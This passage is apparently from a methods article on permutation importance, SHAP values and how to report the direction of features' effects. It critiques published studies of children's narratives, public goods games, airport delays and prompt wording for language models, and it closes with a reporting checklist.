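The SHAP values are the two terms of the formula, so a large enough *a* makes the first feature more important. But its coefficient in the linear regression is *a* times the average of *X*₁³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The second feature's coefficient is *c*. If both features are normally distributed and *a* = *c* = 1, the first feature has a SHAP importance of 0.97 and a coefficient of 0, and the second has a SHAP importance of 0.80 and a coefficient of 1. Permutation importance with squared error gives the same order, with 4 for the first feature and 2 for the second.

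Kim and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment with 100 replications. Each replication had 2,500 cases, and they used 1,200 of those for the explanation. Two features had linear effects, one had a symmetric curved effect, and two interacted with each other. The rest were a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture and pure noise.

| Measure | Mean | Plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between importance and size of coefficient | 0.464 | 0.258 |
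| Share of the top SHAP features that a ranking by coefficients would leave out | 0.558 | 0.091 |
| Share of selected features with no clear direction | 0.556 | 0.092 |
| Share of the linear features' signs that were correct | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Rate of strong directions for features that had none | 0.073 | 0.154 |

More than half of the most important features had no clear direction, but the experiment deliberately included many such features, so this result does not estimate how common they are. For random forests on seven real data sets, the share of selected features whose interval included zero ranged from 0 percent for airfoil noise and power plant output to 36 percent for bike rentals.

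In a model of California house values, average household occupancy ranked second in importance. Its coefficient was −0.028, with a 95 percent interval from −0.122 to 0.066, and the table labels its direction "Ambiguous". Its stability score was 0.149, while the other four features scored at least 0.968.

An interval can include zero because the effect is U-shaped, because it is opposite in different groups, or because there are too few cases to tell. The analyst needs individual curves to distinguish these situations. An interval that excludes zero does not prove that the effect has the same direction in every case. In an earlier example, a feature had an average effect of +0.5 even though raising it changed the prediction from positive to negative in a quarter of the cases.

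Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals do not account for feature selection. Their resampling also keeps the original model, so it does not show whether a retrained model would have the same directions. They tested the table only on models that predict numbers.

### Signs on importance bars

Some charts add a sign to each importance bar by coloring it or pointing it left or right. The bar's length and sign then come from different calculations. A's bar would be positive if the sign came from the correlation between the feature and the predictions, but negative, with the same length, if it came from the average marginal effect. Pointing bars to the left is especially confusing because a permutation importance bar already points left when shuffling improves the score.

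A signed bar also can't show that a feature raises the prediction in some cases and lowers it in others. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. The researchers varied 14 features of the game in experiments with 7,100 participants, then fitted a model to predict how well groups did when players could punish one another. They measured importance by shuffling and examined direction with SHAP plots and interaction plots.

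| Feature | Rise in error after shuffling | Effect on the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Players can communicate | 60% | Raises it |
| Money starts in the shared fund (opt-out) | 18% | Raises it if players can contribute any amount, lowers it if they must contribute all or nothing |
| Longer game | 11.5% | Raises it only if players can communicate |
| Players can reward one another | 4.6% | Raises it |

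A plus sign would fairly describe the effect of communication. For the opt-out rule, the second most important feature, either sign would be wrong for one type of game. Alsobay and colleagues also found that a higher return on contributions consistently raised the predicted result, although this feature had little importance.

A numerical measure of consistency can help separate these cases. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) argues that the size of SHAP values is not enough to judge a feature, and adds measures such as the correlation between the SHAP values and the feature values. It uses the absolute correlation, which drops the sign. Keeping the sign gives a rough guide to direction, though the correlation will be near zero for a U-shaped effect.

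It is better to give the bars only the sign of the drop itself and put the feature's direction in a separate column that names the method. The entry can be "raises", "lowers", "no single direction" or "uncertain". "No single direction" applies when individual curves clearly rise for some cases and fall for others, when most curves change direction within the range of the data, or when the feature is an unordered category. That entry should include the conditions, as in the table above. "Uncertain" is for features whose curves change from one sample or fitted model to the next.

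### Choosing a tool and checking the sign

1. Decide whether the direction should describe the data or the model, and which other features to hold fixed. For the effect of an intervention, work out which features influence which before choosing any tool.
2. For the raw direction in the data, compare the share of positives across bands of the feature. For the adjusted direction, fit a regression that allows for curves and interactions.
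3. For a model, draw individual curves of the predicted probability, together with their average. Predicted classes hide every change that does not cross the threshold.
4. If the feature is strongly correlated with others, add an accumulated local effects plot, and trust the individual curves only near each case's actual value. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) likewise recommends partial dependence and individual curves mainly for independent inputs.
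5. If nearly all the curves go the same way, report that direction and the average marginal effect. Otherwise, look for the feature that separates the rising curves from the falling ones, and report the direction in each group.
6. Repeat the calculation on resampled data and report how often each sign occurs, along with the range of the effect.

As with importance scores, each repetition has to include retraining if the claim is about what such models generally learn. Retraining matters most when features are correlated. Suppose the outcome in the airport example also contains noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the analyst fits a regression to 100 flights:

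standard error of A's coefficient ≈ 3 ÷ (√100 × √(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.5

The true coefficient of −1 is two standard errors below zero, so about 2 percent of samples give the wrong sign. If the correlation were 0.98, the standard error would be about 1.5, and a quarter of samples would give the wrong sign.

In simulations, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*) found that drawing the curves on the training data added almost no bias, and that the larger number of cases helped, especially with accumulated local effects. Held-out data therefore seem to matter less for these curves than for permutation importance. Averaging the curves from several models fitted by cross-validation also reduced the variation due to training, particularly when the models overfitted.

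Comparing different types of model can also help. In simulations with known effects, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* found that SHAP and LIME could give the wrong direction for a feature's effect in the data even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated. Agreement between equally accurate models was a useful sign of reliability, but more so for the features' relative strength than for their direction.

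Resampling cannot show whether the analyst chose the right tool. With enough flights, the raw slope of +0.6 and the adjusted slope of −1 would each keep its sign in nearly every sample. When two tools consistently give opposite signs, the analyst should report both and name the feature that accounts for the difference, which here is the number of passengers.

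## Checking a published chart of children's storytelling

Emma Sharratt and colleagues used permutation importance with balanced accuracy in *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*. They also colored every bar in their charts red or blue to show a direction for each feature.

The children were four or five years old and came from low-income communities in South Africa. Each child looked at six pictures about a cat or a dog, told a story about them in Afrikaans or isiXhosa, and answered questions about it. Experts used the story and answers to judge whether the child needed language support (the positive class). For each language, the researchers had about 200 children for training, 38 in a development set for comparing versions of the models, and 28 in a test set.

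They wanted to learn which features of a story go with a need for support, not to build the most accurate classifier. To limit overfitting, they fitted a separate logistic regression for each of three groups of features:

- Proficiency: the number of words, the number of unique words, the mean length of an utterance in seconds, the articulation rate in characters per second, and a readability score.
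- Grammar: counts of seven parts of speech, such as verbs, nouns and auxiliary (helping) verbs.
- Keywords: counts of ten common words, plus a feature for the choice of story.

The table gives the balanced accuracies in percent.

| Model | Afrikaans, training | Afrikaans, development | isiXhosa, training | isiXhosa, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | 71 | 74 | 69 | 61 |
| Grammar | 69 | 64 | 71 | 64 |
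| Keywords | 76 | 67 | 79 | 71 |
| All features | 82 | 67 | 84 | 63 |

The models with all the features did best on the training children but scored 15 and 21 points lower on the development children, so splitting the features into groups was sensible. The split also means that bars are comparable only within a group, because each group has its own model and starting score, and the grammar model has no word count to compensate when the analyst shuffles the verbs.

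### What the lengths and colors add

Sharratt and colleagues shuffled each feature 100 times in the training data and charted the average drop in balanced accuracy. The colors come from the signs of the regression coefficients. Red means a higher value raises the predicted probability of needing support, and blue means a higher value lowers it.

| Feature | Afrikaans | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|
| Unique words | Most important, blue | Most important, blue |
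| Mean utterance length | Second, blue | Third, blue |
| Number of words | Low importance, red | High importance, blue |
| Articulation rate | Low importance, red | Low importance, red |

In the grammar models, verbs had the longest bar for isiXhosa and auxiliaries stood out for Afrikaans. Among the Afrikaans keywords, *toe* ("then") came first, and using it more often lowered the predicted need for support. The words for "want", *wil* in Afrikaans and *ifuna* in isiXhosa, were both important. *Babaloon*, probably a mispronunciation of the Afrikaans word for balloon, had a red bar, as did unintelligible words in both languages.

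The length of the top bar supports the claim that the proficiency models rely on unique-word counts. Each model classifies the training children worse when these counts are shuffled among them, and no other feature in the group matters as much. The paper takes this high importance to suggest that a larger vocabulary goes with typical development, but only the blue color supports that.

Coloring the bars works better here than for most models because a logistic regression without curves or interactions has one direction per feature, given by the sign of its coefficient. However, each model adjusts only for the other features in the same group, and neither the grammar model nor the keyword model includes the total number of words. A child who tells a longer story will usually use more verbs, nouns and keywords, so the importance of verbs in isiXhosa may partly reflect how long the story is.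 Measuring each part of speech as a share of all words would help separate verb use from story length.

The colors don't show what would help a child. The experts heard the same stories that the features come from, so a rich vocabulary may have influenced their judgment directly. Teaching children to say "want" more often might change a model's prediction without improving their storytelling.

### Two surprising signs

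Sharratt and colleagues were surprised that a higher word count raised the predicted need for support in Afrikaans. A possible explanation is that the model also includes the number of unique words. If two children each use 30 different words, but one says 50 words in total and the other says 90, the second child repeats words more. With unique words held fixed, a higher word count means less varied language, so the red bar doesn't necessarily mean that talkative children need more help.

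The other surprise was articulation rate. In both languages, the model predicts a greater need for support when a child speaks faster. However, box plots of the Afrikaans data show a higher median rate among the children who did not need support, although their rates varied widely. In isiXhosa, the two groups spoke at similar rates.

The researchers suggest that children who tell short, simple stories may speak faster, while complex stories take more time to plan. If that were the whole explanation, the Afrikaans children who needed support should have had the higher median. The explanation could still hold among children with similar vocabularies and utterance lengths, and the coefficient reflects that comparison. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* and *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (2026) both distinguish adjusted associations like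 this one from raw ones.

The conflict could come from adjustment for the other features, but the coefficient could also have the wrong sign by chance, or the group means could differ in the opposite direction from the medians. A regression on articulation rate alone would help to distinguish these explanations, since its coefficient normally has the same sign as the difference between the group means. If that sign is negative, adding the other features changed it to positive. Refitting the full proficiency model on resampled children would then show how often the positive sign recurs. Until someone does this, the short red bar is weak evidence for any theory about how fast children speak.

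### How much one child counts

The class shares in the paper let us estimate how much one changed prediction moves balanced accuracy. The training-set counts below are approximate.

| Data | Children who need support | Other children | Effect of one child who needs support | Effect of one other child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, training | 72 | 128 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Afrikaans, development | 12 | 26 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
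| isiXhosa, training | 94 | 106 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| isiXhosa, development | 20 | 18 | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |

On the Afrikaans training data, one or two more errors among the children who need support would produce a one-point bar. Repeating the shuffle a hundred times makes the average drop precise for these children, but the ranking might still differ for another 200 children. If the model is about equally accurate for both classes, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is roughly 3 points with the training counts and 8 with the development counts. The Afrikaans proficiency model scored 74 on the development set and 71 on the training set, but a difference this small is not evidence that it works better on new children.

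Sharratt and colleagues give two reasons for computing importance on the training data. They wanted to learn about the features from the data, not to measure performance, and the larger set gives more robust results. The second reason is good, because a single child in the development set can move the Afrikaans score by 4 points. But importance computed on the training data also reflects patterns that occur only in the training children. The isiXhosa proficiency model is 19 points better than guessing on the training set and only 11 points better on the development set.

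With cross-validation, the analyst would not have to choose between a small held-out set and a larger training set. The analyst could divide the 200 children into five parts, fit the model on four, shuffle the features in the fifth, and repeat this until each part had been held out once. The Afrikaans results would then use all 72 children who needed support, and no model would score a child it had trained on. The analyst would have to choose the ten keywords again in each round, because using the held-out children to choose them would make the keywords look too useful.

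The researchers also explain why they did not rank the features by their coefficients. The features have different units, and rescaling them before training made the models substantially worse on the development data. They therefore kept the raw values and used permutation importance, which does not depend on the units once the model is fitted.

The researchers could also have multiplied each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation after training. This gives the change in the log-odds for a typical difference between children, keeps the sign, and doesn't change the model. Rescaling before training gives a different result only because the researchers used a penalty on large coefficients. With raw values, the penalty falls more heavily on features that need a large coefficient because their numbers are small, which can affect the coefficients' signs as well as their sizes.

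### Stories no child could tell

Shuffling the proficiency features can create a story with more unique words than words. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows from shuffling the two columns separately. The example below uses invented children and an invented formula with the same signs as the Afrikaans model:

log-odds of needing support = 0.05 × words − 0.15 × unique words

| Child | Words | Unique words | Log-odds | Unique words after swapping | Log-odds after swapping |
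|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | −1.00 | 45 | −5.50 |
| B | 90 | 45 | −2.25 | 15 | 2.25 |

Child A now has 45 unique words in a story of 25 words. The swap widens the gap between the two log-odds from 1.25 to 7.75. In real stories the two terms partly cancel, because longer stories contain more unique words, but the shuffle removes this cancellation. Some of the length of the top Afrikaans bar may therefore come from impossible stories. Shuffling the two counts together would avoid this.

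### A game experiment and an airport

The public goods study by Alsobay and colleagues shows importance and direction in separate panels of its main chart. The researchers shuffled each feature 30 times in 20 new experiments that they had not used for training. They had drawn each rule of those games at random, independently of the other rules, so shuffling generally produces a set of rules that they could have drawn.

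The chart's error bars cover only the variation between shuffles, but 20 experiments are few, and a different 20 might give different bars. The chart also leaves out one input, the group's efficiency (its earnings relative to full cooperation) in the same game without punishment. The caption notes the omission and explains that this input is not one of the game's rules. But a rule such as allowing communication can also affect efficiency without punishment, so the two inputs may contain some of the same information. The bar for communication shows the effect of shuffling only that column, and readers cannot see how much the model relies on the omitted input.

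The discussion claims more than the bars show when it says that the cost and impact of punishment have negligible effects. A feature with a short bar can still have a consistent effect, as the return on contributions does in this study. Earlier in the paper, the researchers are more careful and mention overfitting as another possible reason why the bar for the strength of punishment relative to its cost is short.

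Lemay and Bastin acknowledge that the importance scores don't give the direction of a feature's effect, and they recommend partial dependence, individual curves or SHAP values to show it. But their only charts of the models are importance charts, and their other plots show raw punctuality against features such as temperature and precipitation. No plot shows whether a longer walk from security raises or lowers the predicted risk of delay, although they assume an answer in their explanation about favored flights and nearer gates.

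They also don't name the score behind the bars, which matters because their choice of model depended on the score. They selected the models by average F1, weighted by class size. For departures, gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, narrowly beat the random forest.

| Model | Delayed flights identified | Punctual flights identified | Balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
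|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 36% | 92% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 61% | 76% | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The forest would have been chosen on balanced accuracy, so the airport would have received a chart of a different model. The number of cases is a strength of this study. The test set has 10,270 delayed departures, so changing the prediction for one of them changes balanced accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

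### Predicting which prompts work

Researchers also use permutation importance to study how AI systems behave. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) asked why some prompts work better than others. The task was to classify software requirements as functional (what a program does) or non-functional (qualities such as speed or security). Each prompt contained definitions of the two classes. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100 pairs of definitions 90 times, which gave 9,000 prompts. Five other language models then classified 625 requirements with every prompt.

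A random forest predicted a prompt's average F1 from 124 features of its wording, with an R² of 0.42. The most important feature was the share of grammatical links that form noun compounds, such as "quality requirements". A separate direction profile gives each group of features a signed score. This score is −1.0 for the group of four length features, which means that longer definitions, longer words and more sentences go with worse results. The paper does not explain how the researchers calculated this score, and it does not state how many times they shuffled each feature or on which data.

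The four length features had the highest average importance of any group, but a forest that used only them had an R² of 0.003, compared with 0.375 for one that used only the features for grammatical relations. Motger and colleagues conclude that length is a proxy for dense sentence structure, but a good proxy should predict something by itself. Length may instead help only in combination with other features, like a suppressor variable.

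The way the researchers split the data suggests another explanation. They spread the types of rewriting evenly across the ten cross-validation folds, but they do not report keeping the 90 versions of a definition together. If they didn't, the forest could have identified a definition from its wording and based its prediction on how well the other versions performed. A feature that helps identify definitions could then be important without predicting anything on its own. Holding out whole definitions would test this and show whether the R² of 0.42 holds for new definitions.

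The paper advises people to use fewer noun compounds, which is a causal claim. The experiment varied 30 features from four other groups, but not the share of compounds. To test the advice, researchers could rewrite the same definitions with and without compounds and compare the results.

Another recent study, Shan, Lee and Hao's *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), uses the name "permutation importance" for a different measure. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They then shuffled a feature in the training data, retrained the classifier, and recorded how far its accuracy fell on held-out texts, so the bars in their chart don't measure how much a single classifier relies on a feature. They found the direction of a feature's effect by comparing the means of the two groups. Lexical diversity, the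 share of words in a text that are unique, was two standard deviations higher in the AI-generated texts.

*CrossHallu* (2026) uses the usual method to study a detector of false statements by language models, shuffling whole groups of features 20 times on test data and measuring the drop in AUC. When the detector was applied to a language other than the one it was trained on, the drops were small for all three groups. The paper attributes this to the detector's weak performance in that language, rather than concluding that none of the features matter.

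### A reporting checklist

The table compares how four of the studies report their charts.

| Study | Data for shuffling | Score | Shuffles per feature | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharratt and colleagues | Training children | Balanced accuracy | 100 | Coefficient signs |
| Alsobay and colleagues | New experiments | Root mean squared error | 30 | SHAP and interaction plots |
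| Lemay and Bastin | Test flights | Not named | Not given | None for the models |
| Motger and colleagues | Not stated | Not named | Not given | Signed score, method not explained |

A report on permutation importance should include the following:

1. The score, its value before shuffling, and its value for random guessing. For balanced accuracy, give the true positive and true negative rates and the threshold too.
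2. The number of cases in each class, and how far one changed prediction moves the score.
3. The data used for shuffling, and whether related cases, such as flights on the same day or versions of the same prompt, stayed on one side of the split.
4. Whether the model stayed fixed or the analyst retrained it after shuffling.
5. The number of repetitions and the meaning of any whiskers. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria detection in blood cells, reports 30 repetitions on held-out data and the standard deviation between them. A second interval should cover the choice of cases, and a third the retraining if the claim goes beyond one model.
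6. A bar for every input, with the sign of the drop intact.
7. Which features are strongly correlated, what happens when the analyst shuffles them together, and whether shuffling creates impossible cases. For random forests, the test by Foote and Krizanc can help with the last question.
8. The direction in a separate column, with the method that produced it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) has such a table for SHAP importance. Whether a human wrote the review comment has an importance of 0.045 and a directionality of 0.99, while automatic triggering of the review has 0.041 and −0.96.
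9. Which other features the direction holds fixed, next to the raw difference between the classes. If the two disagree, say so.
10. The evidence for any causal advice, such as random assignment of the feature, since the length of a bar is not enough.
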